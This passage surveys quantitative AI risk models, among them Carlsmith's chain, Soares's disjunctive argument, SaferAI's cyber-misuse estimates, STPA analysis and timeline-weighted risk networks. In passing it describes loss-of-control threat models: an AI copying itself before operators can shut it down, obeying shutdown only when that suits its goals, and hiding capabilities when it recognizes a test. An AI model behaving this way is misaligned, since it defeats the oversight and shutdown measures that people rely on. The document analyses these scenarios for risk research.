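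Pilditch takes one of the two 65% figures from Cotra's work on computing power and the other from Carlsmith, and treats them as independent, which leaves a 42% chance that both conditions hold. But Carlsmith's 65% was already the probability that building APS systems would be both possible and affordable. If the two conditions always occurred together, the risk by 2070 would be 2.4% instead of 1.6%.

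The network is more informative about how much it matters whether people can recognize a dangerous system. If they can recognize one that is misaligned and uncontrollable, the chance that they want it falls from 80% to 1%, which makes them less likely to build it and much less likely to deploy it. By the same hand calculation, the risk by 2070 is about 0.2% if dangerous features are always visible and 2.9% if they never are. Carlsmith's chain has no single number that someone could change to see this effect.

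That result depends on the generous assumption that developers who recognize the danger almost always lose interest. A company might stay interested if it expects its rival to go ahead. The network also calculates each year separately, so an incident in 2040 can't make people more careful in 2041. Froolow's later time-dependent model addresses another timing problem by letting alignment and catastrophe arrive in either order.

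### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

An event is conjunctive if it needs several conditions to hold together, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Catastrophe is conjunctive in Carlsmith's chain, but Soares thinks survival is the conjunctive outcome. He puts the chance of ruin within current lifetimes above 90% in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which he wrote as So8res (2022).

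Soares divides what has to go right into three parts. World conditions must give a leading organization enough time to build an aligned AGI and use it to prevent others from destroying the world. Technical researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, partly without an AGI to study. The organization's managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its members must not leak the technology.

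One objection is that this commits the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is competent. Each requirement has a 90% chance of being met if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't, which makes 26% overall. With three requirements, multiplying the overall chances gives a 1.8% chance of survival, but the correct figure is 14.7%. With ten, multiplying gives less than one in 700,000, but the correct figure is about 7%.

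So8res therefore rests most of the case on doubts about the world's competence, not on the length of the list. His main evidence that a warning would not lead the world to handle AI competently is how governments responded to Covid-19. A reader who expects governments and companies to handle AI much better than they handled the pandemic has little reason to accept the 90%. One commenter also pointed out that the list assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith gives the corresponding step only 40%.

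MTAIR's modellers reply that a list of requirements for success probably rules out muddling through. Humanity never had a complete plan for surviving nuclear weapons, and it has survived so far through partial measures and luck. Soares partly agrees, because a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. The modellers accept that AI could be different if many groups can build it and any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

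In practice, the two framings differ most in how they treat possibilities that nobody has listed. In Carlsmith's chain, humanity survives if any proposition is false, so every omitted route to catastrophe counts as survival. Soares's list does the opposite, counting every omitted route to survival as ruin. The two would agree if their probabilities were complete and consistent, but nobody can list every route.

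Splitting the argument differently also changes the probability reached by someone with no opinion. Giving every step 50% for lack of evidence yields 1.6% from Carlsmith's six propositions and 12.5% from his three. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a related problem in a model that sorts the ways humanity might survive into layers. Grossi argues that an indifferent person should give doom a higher probability than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to one another.

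The choice of structure can affect the result more than any number in the model. Averaging Carlsmith's original 5% and Soares's 90% with equal weights gives about 48%, ignoring the difference in their deadlines. Moving ten percentage points of weight from one to the other changes the result by 8.5 points, more than Carlsmith's entire estimate. MTAIR's modellers suggest developing a model of each kind and comparing them in detail. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that policymakers also use ways of describing uncertainty that don't involve asking experts for a probability.

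## Risk networks fed by test results and incident data

Nearly every number in Carlsmith's chain and Pilditch's network is somebody's judgement. Some narrower models from 2025 and 2026 replace part of that judgement with crime statistics and AI test scores. They mostly cover deliberate misuse, where attackers already exist and there are records of their attacks.

The most detailed is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 study led by the AI risk management group SaferAI. The team estimated how much AI adds to the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

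### A baseline without AI

The best-documented example is ransomware, in which criminals steal or lock a company's data and demand payment. The team first estimated the yearly damage to small and medium-sized companies if AI gave the criminals no significant help:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, because an attack has to succeed at every one. The team gave nine of the steps probabilities between 50% and 90%. The damage is about $650,000 for recovery plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay around $550,000 each.

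The sources for these figures often disagree. One survey firm put recovery costs for companies of about this size at $1.5 million in 2024 and $638,000 in 2025. Failed attacks rarely become public, so the probabilities for individual steps are informed guesses that one outside expert reviewed. As a check, the team scaled up the gangs' implied income to the roughly 3,000 people it thinks work in this trade. The result was $600 million, fairly close to an industry estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024, although the 3,000 is also an estimate.

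### From a test score to a risk factor

To add AI to the risk model, the team used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty, then asked experts to estimate each risk factor for attackers with an AI that can solve a given task and all the easier ones. Repeating the question for harder tasks maps benchmark scores to estimated risk factors.

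Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system the team knew of had solved five of the 47 BountyBench tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had failed 12 of them. By the same rule, a system that solved only the hardest task would count as able to solve the nine easiest. The team acknowledges the procedure is imperfect.

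Some factors also have no suitable benchmark. The team used Cybench as the benchmark for ransom negotiations, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well criminals could encrypt a victim's files. Many of the experts struggled to relate such puzzles to negotiation.

The crime statistics and test scores are measurements, but the mapping between them is still opinion. Controlled trials could test that mapping for existing AI systems by comparing attackers with and without AI help, but they would be expensive and couldn't cover future systems.

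### Human and simulated experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave two rounds of estimates, with a group discussion in between. The ransomware scenario required 50 estimates per round, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told it to answer as five different experts.

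The team compared simulated and human experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. In some comparisons, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

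It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third as large. The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, which makes little sense because that AI could also solve the easier ones.

### What the simulation found

In the study's Bayesian network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the risk factors. This partly captures how an AI good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others. As in Carlsmith's chain, each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. The network can therefore be used to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not most other probabilities, such as how likely one step is to succeed if another fails.

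Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps together the answers of someone who is pessimistic throughout, which Froolow's mixed forecasts separated. These are the simulated experts' results for yearly ransomware damage to small and medium-sized companies:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
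|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The team compared simulated means with each other and found that AI had increased the estimated risk. The small gap between the $103 million and the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI added nothing, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the simulated results have a long upper tail that puts their mean well above their most likely value. The uncertainty is still much larger than the effect of better AI. The first row covers a 200-fold range, and moving to the second less than doubles the most likely value.

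The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. It lowered the estimate in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers.

Part of the fall may come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. As an invented example, suppose the damage per attack without AI is between zero and $10 million, and most likely $1 million. The mean is then $2.3 million. A simulated expert puts the damage with AI between $0.8 million and $1.8 million, and most likely $1.2 million. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen by almost half, to $1.2 million. The team found that the simulated experts often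 gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's.

The espionage result is doubtful for another reason. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's November 2025 report that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. That is hard to reconcile with estimates that AI slightly reduces such a group's attempts, success rate and damage, although one campaign doesn't establish a trend.

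The SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Its model holds defences fixed and assumes that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards. October 2025 is a long time ago in AI development, so the second row is probably the better guide to current systems. The mapping stops at that row, so an AI that easily solved the hardest tasks would get the same estimates as one that barely solved them.

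### Estimating damage or setting a threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose a Bayesian network for deciding when a risk has become intolerable. AI companies already publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". The proposed network would instead give a probability for each level of risk (low, medium, high or intolerable), and evaluators would update it as evidence arrived.

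In 2026, proponents of both designs compared them in a paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, written by Jackson and colleagues. The main differences are:

| | Scenario by scenario | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much yearly damage does AI add to one kind of attack? | Has a risk crossed a level that should trigger action? |
| Structure | Attackers × attempts × success × damage | Connected variables for AI, attackers, defences and deployment |
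| What it needs | Past attack data, relevant benchmarks, and experts who can connect the two | An agreed threshold, a probability table for each variable, and regular new evidence |
| Defences | Fixed | Can change |

The threshold network can combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations. If an expert gives an attack a 30% chance of success, the modeller might count this as ten observations, three of them successes. If investigators then record two successes in 20 real attempts, the updated estimate is 5 out of 30, or 17%. The expert's opinion matters less as real cases accumulate.

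A scenario model's output can't always be compared directly with a threshold. The 95th percentile in the ransomware results means there is a 5% chance that the average yearly damage is above $1.7 billion, not a 5% chance of a billion-dollar attack. An average of $100 million a year could come from a hundred attacks that cost $1 million each, or from one $10 billion attack per century. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so only the $10 billion attack would count. The SaferAI team recommends modelling such extreme events separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when they estimate an average.

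Neither design can determine how much risk people should accept. Jackson, Raman and colleagues call this a choice for society, and note that those who bear the risk of cyberattacks usually have little say in that choice.

### What the workshop left open

Both designs borrow from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the smaller failures that could cause it. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study applied this method to nuclear power plants on a large scale. The method works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI. Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation for AI therefore starts from a system's abilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace paths from these to possible harms, and backwards from each harm, then assign broad risk bands instead of exact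 probabilities.

The workshop paper lists several unsolved problems in structuring risk models. Researchers have not agreed which kind of diagram suits which risk, and results from different kinds are hard to compare. The number of pairs of variables that might be correlated also grows quickly, from ten pairs with five variables to 45 with ten. Most models assume the variables are independent, although an AI that can write malicious software can probably also help to hide it. Modelling how attackers and defenders react to each other would make a network more realistic, but every added link needs another estimate, and when data are scarce, a detailed network can be less reliable than a simple one.

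The workshop participants increasingly favoured using several models. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank safeguards in the same order, which may be enough to choose between the safeguards. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same benchmarks or experts.

Expert estimates are hard to elicit because few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well. Professional forecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody has established whether they can judge how much an AI helps with one technical step. AI-simulated experts are inexpensive, but using them is circular because an AI estimates the danger of systems like itself. Policymakers may also distrust the results, even if accurate.

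Validation is harder still, because there have been no AI catastrophes to compare with the predictions. The participants suggested partial checks:

- Vary the inputs and see whether the conclusions change.
- Run randomized trials of single steps, such as how much an AI helps novice hackers, and compare the results with the model's estimates.
- Record the evidence behind each assumption, and revise the model when that evidence changes instead of on a fixed schedule.

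Jackson, Raman and colleagues also suggest testing whether a network given only data from before the AI-assisted attacks of 2025 would predict them. This would be demanding, but passing would give no assurance that the network could predict attacks of a completely new kind.

### When every part works as intended

Some safety engineers object that accidents can happen without any component failing. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this idea to AI. (The lead author is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who co-created ASI-PATH.)

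System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) describes people and technology as control loops. A controller, such as a human operator, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Accidents happen when the loop no longer keeps the process within safe limits. In the accompanying procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts first list the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draw the control loops. Next, they ask when each control action would be dangerous, since it might be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too long or short. Finally, they look for what could cause each dangerous case.

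Suppose an alarm, an operator and an off switch each work 99% of the time. Multiplying gives a 97% chance that the company can stop an AI agent. But if the response takes ten minutes and the agent can copy itself to another computer in two, the response comes too late even when all three work. These numbers are invented, but Barrett and colleagues identify the difference in speed between people and AI as a likely source of badly timed control actions. They also describe an AI that obeys a shutdown command only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. Past successful shutdowns would then be poor evidence that the next one will work.

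Defenders of risk networks can reply that a modeller need not treat the components separately. A variable for whether the AI acts faster than the operator would fix the first example, and the workshop paper mentions dated variables and feedback between attack and defence as possible extensions. Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation also covers interactions, as well as dangers that come from an AI being competent. This answers the objection only for interactions that somebody has already thought of, while STPA is a method for finding more of them.

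STPA identifies dangers without estimating their probability, and Barrett and colleagues don't claim that it finds them all. They analysed a simple loop in which a human controls a process that contains an AI, and didn't cover groups of AI agents, self-improving systems or alignment. STPA and risk networks work better together, since STPA helps analysts choose what to include in a network and the network shows which dangers matter most. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both this paper and the workshop paper, so he evidently sees a use for both methods.

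### From misuse to loss of control

The baseline is the hardest part of the cybersecurity method to reuse. Criminals attacked companies before AI, so a modeller can start from the historical rate of attacks and estimate how much AI adds. Nobody has lost control of an AI with catastrophic results, and multiplying a historical rate of zero by any factor still gives zero. The SaferAI team describes the same problem for kinds of attack that don't yet occur. A modeller has to estimate the probability of a catastrophic loss of control from scratch, as Carlsmith did, and his reviewers' answers differed by a factor of more than three million.

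Benchmark scores are also less informative about loss of control than about misuse. In a misuse model, the motive comes from human attackers who use the AI's abilities, while in a loss-of-control model it comes from the AI itself, and ability tests don't measure it. An AI that recognizes a test might also behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Cybersecurity has a standard catalogue of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, but the workshop paper found no equivalent for loss of control.

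The procedures for collecting and combining estimates carry over with little change. Some of the estimates do too, because an AI trying to escape would need many of the same hacking skills as a criminal. Developers can also measure how often their monitoring catches staged escape attempts. A loss-of-control network could therefore use test results to estimate the probability that an attempt would succeed. The probability that an AI would make a serious attempt would still be based mostly on opinion, and halving it would halve the estimated risk from such attempts.

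## Feeding forecasts of AI arrival dates into a risk network

A risk network for loss of control needs an arrival date mainly because the date determines how long researchers have to make the AI safe. The MTAIR map calculates the date with a small compute-centric model built into the risk network.

### From a budget to a date

The map's hardware module divides the money a project could spend in a given year by the price of computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project can spend $10 billion at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which buys 10²⁸ FLOP, and that HLMI needs 10³¹ FLOP. If budgets double every two years and the price halves every two and a half, the project can afford HLMI in about 11 years. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every two and a half years, the project can afford it in less than eight.

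The actual module uses uncertain trends instead of steady ones. The price falls at the pace of Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, until a year the user estimates. It then falls at a new and unknown rate, with some chance each year of levelling off. Budgets start from the most expensive AI project of 2021, may rise quickly for some years, and then follow world GDP. A large government project would raise them to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, the level of the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

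For the compute requirement, the team adapted four of Cotra's anchors and added a fifth, which extrapolates how deep learning's benchmark scores rise with computing power. In the model, each path to HLMI succeeds in the first year that the project has both the hardware and the software or data the path requires, and HLMI arrives when the first path succeeds.

Using the date of the earliest path biases the forecast towards early dates. Suppose two paths will both succeed in 2040, and the modeller's estimate for each is equally likely to be five years too early or five years too late. The earlier of the two estimates is then 2035 three times out of four, and 2037.5 on average. Within each path, using the date of the last requirement to be met creates the opposite bias, towards late dates. The team did not know which bias was larger and corrected neither.

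The map also estimates the date in a way that doesn't depend on how HLMI would be built. One method starts from the record of other ambitious scientific projects, such as nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. By the team's rough count, these succeed at a rate of about 2.3% per year of serious effort. A project that has gone a long time without success is probably hard, so the method sets the chance of success in any year at 1 ÷ (Y + m), where Y is the number of years without success and m is about 44. Counting from 1956, the chance for 2022 was 1 ÷ (66 + 44), or 0.9%. Applying the formula to later years gives a median date of about 2130.

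A weighted average combines the methods, and the weights can affect the result as much as any hardware estimate. As of 2022, the formula gives an 11% chance of HLMI by the end of 2035. If the compute-based method gives 50%, equal weights produce a combined estimate of 31%, and weighting the compute-based method nine to one produces 46%.

The date then enters the safety modules as a deadline, because a research agenda helps only if it succeeds before HLMI arrives.

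### Weighting the risk by the arrival date

Any timeline distribution can enter a risk network in the same way:

P(catastrophe) = sum over all dates t of P(arrival at t) × P(catastrophe | arrival at t)

In this invented case, if AI arrives early, safety work is less likely to be adequate, and inadequate safety work is more likely to end in catastrophe. Adequate safety work always prevents catastrophe.

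| Arrival | Probability | Safety inadequate | Catastrophe if inadequate | Risk given this date | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 16.0% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 35% | 60% | 40% | 24% | 8.4% |
| Later | 25% | 40% | 30% | 12% | 3.0% |
| All dates | 100% | | | | **27.4%** |

A second forecaster agrees with every number about safety but gives AI a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of arriving in the three periods. The products become 4%, 7.2% and 7.2%, and the total falls to 18.4%. The two totals differ by nine percentage points only because the forecasters disagree about timing. They would also prepare for different futures, because if a catastrophe happens, the chance that AI arrived in 2027 is 58% on the first forecast and 22% on the second.

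The median date is a poor substitute for the whole distribution in this sum. The first forecaster's median falls between 2028 and 2030, where the risk is 24%, and the second's falls in the last period, where it is 12%. Both figures are too low because they leave out the extra danger of an early arrival. The risk in the "later" row also has to average in the futures where the AI never arrives, which carry no risk of this kind.

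A smaller problem is that wide periods make the risk jump at their boundaries. In the table, an AI that arrives in January 2028 is much safer than one that arrives in December 2027. A smooth curve would avoid the jump, but someone has to decide how steeply the risk falls.

Gan offers one such curve. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose that rate so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the AI Futures Project's 75% risk to 40%. Applying the same formula to other pauses gives these approximate results:

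| Length of pause | None | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at Gan's rate | 75% | 57% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| Risk if research is half as productive | 75% | 66% | 57% | 41% | 20% |

The steepness of this curve is disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He takes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to imply that the United States could probably manage it without an international agreement. The first row of the table can't settle the dispute in Lifland's favour, because its rate comes from his own group's judgements. The steepness matters to a risk modeller because, if extra time makes little difference to safety, the risk is nearly the same for every arrival date and the timeline forecast hardly affects the total.

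Time is also an imperfect measure of preparation, because researchers may learn more from a month studying a system close to the dangerous one than from a month studying a much earlier system. This is one reason *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) divides development into phases, and a later pause can be more valuable than an earlier one. A network that includes only the number of years before arrival leaves out this difference.

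### Milestones that do not match

The arrival date in the formula has to refer to the same kind of AI as the risk, but forecasts often refer to a different kind. Cotra forecast transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on the world. Davidson extended her method to AGI, which Open Philanthropy describes as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Carlsmith's chain is about APS systems, which must have strategic awareness and be able to plan but don't have to be good at everything.

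Researchers don't agree on the order in which APS systems, transformative AI and AGI will arrive. According to the workshop on MTAIR's numerical model, Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI. The forecaster Matthew Barnett expects AGI first, then APS systems, then transformative AI. If Kokotajlo is right, anyone who feeds a date for transformative AI into Carlsmith's chain would expect the danger too late. The workshop participants thought AGI forecasts could not easily be adapted to APS systems, because most such forecasts extrapolate test scores, and an AI could pass many tests without being able to plan.

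Transformative AI is an especially awkward input because its definition includes part of the outcome the network is supposed to estimate. An AI that seized control of the world would meet the definition, and if forecasters count that as an arrival, the arrival date already depends on whether a takeover succeeds.

Milestones from a single model can be far enough apart in time to change the risk estimate. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but gave only a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Suppose the 40%, 35% and 25% in the invented case refer to the first milestone, but the risk figures refer to the second. If half of the 2027 arrivals slip into the next period, and a fifth of the 2028–2030 arrivals slip into the last one, the weights become 20%, 48% and 32%, and the risk falls from 27.4%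 to 23.4%.

The simplest repair is to add a variable for the gap between the two milestones. Its distribution can be wide. In a 2014 survey cited in *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Those answers are too old to use now, but they show that the date of one milestone may be a poor guide to the date of the next.

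A modeller also has to remove any arrival estimate that the risk network already contains. One example is Carlsmith's 65% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070. Multiplying it by a timeline distribution would discount the risk twice for uncertainty about arrival.

### Early arrival and fast takeoff

The same assumption can affect both the date and the speed of takeoff. Davidson's median estimate for training AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he notes that a lower requirement would make takeoff significantly faster. It would also bring AGI sooner, since developers could afford it earlier.

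Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and so are fast and slow takeoff. The invented risks are:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 70% | 20% |
| Late arrival | 20% | 10% |

If the date and the speed are independent, each cell has a 25% chance and the total risk is 30%. If instead 80% of early arrivals lead to a fast takeoff, compared with 20% of late ones, the chance of early arrival with a fast takeoff rises to 40% and the total risk rises to 36%. The separate forecasts for date and speed are the same in both cases.

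The correlation changes the total risk only because an early arrival and a fast takeoff make each other more dangerous. If each added a fixed number of percentage points to the risk, the correlation would not change the total. It would still change the risk for someone who learns that AI has arrived early. In the table above, that person faces a 60% risk with the correlation and a 45% risk without it.

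Taking arrival dates from one model, such as METR's, and takeoff speeds from another can break the correlation between them without anyone noticing. A risk network can preserve the correlation by taking both values from the same simulated future in the AI Futures Project's model, calculating the risk for that pair, and repeating this for thousands of futures. Separate summary distributions of dates and speeds aren't enough, because they don't show which dates go with which speeds.

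The forecast and the risk network must also define takeoff the same way. Davidson forecasts a slower takeoff if he measures from the automation of 20% of AI research instead of 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy. He then gives about a 30% chance that it takes less than three years and a 70% chance that it takes less than ten.

### Counting a slowdown twice

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown when they forecast arrival dates. If a risk network has a variable for a slowdown policy but uses the same dates whether or not the slowdown happens, it leaves out the policy's most direct effect.

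That effect can be large. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, with a 15% cap from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In the invented case, a year's delay moves every 2027 arrival into the second period. If arrivals between 2028 and 2030 are spread evenly, it also moves a third of those into the last one. The risk falls from 27.4% to 19.6%. If the government has a 30% chance of imposing the cap, the overall risk is

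70% × 27.4% + 30% × 19.6% = 25.1%

The double counting starts when the modeller asks an expert how much the cap would improve safety. The expert thinks about what researchers could do with another year and says that it would cut the risk by about 28%. Moving the arrival dates already includes this improvement. If the modeller also applies the expert's cut, the extra year is counted twice, as a later arrival and as better safety, and the risk under the cap falls to 14% and the overall risk to 23.4%.

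A forecaster who thinks a policy might slow AI development will give a later median arrival date. A risk network that then delays arrival because of that policy counts its effect twice. Asking forecasters for two distributions, one with the policy and one without it, would help avoid this.

Some policies affect safety in other ways besides changing when advanced AI arrives. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The first requirement mostly delays arrival, while the second also makes each month of safety research more productive. In Gan's scenario, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. The network therefore needs one arrow from the policy to the arrival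 date and another to the pace of safety research. The expert should estimate the second effect per month, so that the delay isn't counted twice.

### A copy of the network for every year

AI products bring in revenue, which pays for larger training runs, which produce better AI products. A Bayesian network can represent this loop only if each variable has a date, as with the two hasty rivals. The modeller copies the network for each time step and draws arrows from one copy to the next.

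As an example with invented numbers, suppose each year has two variables, whether spending on AI is high and whether progress is good. Spending is equally likely to be high or normal in 2027. Progress is good with probability 60% if spending is high and 30% if it is normal. Spending is high the next year with probability 80% after a good year and 30% after a poor one. AI arrives after two good years.

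Progress in 2027 has a 45% chance of being good. If it is, the chance of good progress in 2028 is 80% × 60% + 20% × 30%, or 54%. The chance that both years are good is therefore 45% × 54%, or about 24%. The second good year could instead come in 2029 in two ways, which together have a 20% chance. The network's own timeline distribution is therefore 24% for 2028, 20% for 2029 and 56% for later.

Good years tend to follow one another, which makes early arrival more likely. Ignoring this feedback and multiplying the overall chance of a good year in 2027 by the overall chance of one in 2028 would give about 21% for 2028 instead of 24%.

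Adding safety research, government policy and the chance of catastrophe to every copy would replace the separate timeline model. Policy in one year could then delay AI in the next while safety research continued, so nobody would have to add the effect of the delay by hand. The number of variables grows quickly, but the number of probabilities need not, because every year after the first can use the same tables.

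This works only if each copy contains everything about the past that still matters. In the example, AI arrives after two good years, so the network needs a variable that counts good years in addition to those for spending and progress. It also needs a running total of safety knowledge. Sharing tables between years also assumes that the world works the same way every year.

The length of the time step matters most during a takeoff. In Gan's scenario without regulation, the hazard rises from 0.5% a month at the start to 120% a month at the end, and AI covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three months. (The hazard is an instantaneous rate, so it can exceed 100%; a full month at 120% would carry a risk of about 70%.) A network with yearly copies would put low-risk months and extremely dangerous ones in the same step, so it couldn't show anyone reacting in between. Monthly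 copies would be better, at least once AI has automated coding.

### Froolow's race between alignment and catastrophe

Carlsmith's chain leaves out the possibility that researchers solve alignment after dangerous AI appears but before it causes a catastrophe. Froolow, whose earlier survey supplied the numbers for the "dissolving" argument, built a second model in which the order of events can vary.

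The model has three possible outcomes, and whichever comes first prevents the others. In the first, AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. In the second, researchers solve alignment. In the third, something else ruins humanity's future, such as a pandemic, an asteroid, a permanent dictatorship or people who deliberately misuse AI. Each step toward an outcome has a probability and takes a certain amount of time. Froolow kept the probabilities at their survey averages, drew the times at random from the survey answers, and ran the model thousands of times.

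Including the race between alignment and catastrophe lowered the risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of almost a third, though Froolow had not changed the respondents' opinions about any step. The risk fell because about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment first, and the simulation includes their answers. Comparing only the medians would make alignment arrive too late every time, since the median date was between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment.

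The overall risk of catastrophe falls by less than the full 3.1 percentage points, because another disaster happens first in some of the runs where AI no longer causes the catastrophe.

The result also depends on treating alignment as a single event. Until researchers solve it they have no protection, and afterwards the risk from out-of-control AI is zero forever. This example tests that assumption with an invented hazard of 2% a year over 40 years:

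| Progress in alignment | Risk over 40 years |
|---|---|
| No protection for 20 years, then complete protection | 33% |
| Protection improves steadily and is complete after 20 years | 18% |
| No protection for 20 years, then the hazard halves and stays there | 45% |
| The hazard falls steadily to half over 20 years and stays there | 39% |

The one-step assumption can therefore bias the risk estimate in either direction. It overstates the risk if partial solutions help along the way, and understates it if the final solution is incomplete, if some developers don't use it, or if it stops working on more advanced AI. Froolow explored only the possibility that the assumption overstates the risk. In an extra version of the model, researchers can also succeed by developing a test that detects misaligned AI before anyone hands it power, assuming governments would then ban unsafe systems. This lowered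 the estimated risk considerably, and Froolow guessed that a convincing model of alignment in several steps might halve it. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up gradually and never removes the hazard completely, so the model includes both partial protection and an incomplete solution.

The two models also differ on how much a delay reduces risk. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk in Froolow's model, while a 12-month pause has nearly the same effect in Gan's. Much of the difference comes from when the extra time occurs. Froolow's respondents expected alignment to take decades of ordinary research, whereas Gan's pause begins when AI can already do all of a company's coding. Neither figure is a measurement, and the estimated benefit of a delay in a risk network would differ greatly depending on which model supplied its curve.

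Froolow's comparison also assumes that inventing AI later wouldn't change the alignment date. If AI systems do much of the alignment research, delaying AI also delays alignment, and 46 extra years would improve safety less than the model implies. A network that repeats its variables for each year could represent this with an arrow from AI's abilities in one year to alignment progress in the next.

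## Warning incidents and whether governments respond to them

A network that repeats its variables every year can represent how an accident in one year changes what governments do in the next. Whether incidents are worth adding depends on how often governments act on them and how much time governments have to respond.

### Warning shots and fire alarms

A warning shot is a visible AI incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. A fire alarm is an event that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act on a danger at once. The MTAIR map includes fire alarms as a possible spur to safety research. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as the typical warning shot. Its typical fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people widely agree that general human-level reasoning would follow soon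 after. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, but there was no such agreement, so the result was not a fire alarm.

The comparison with fire comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to respond mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

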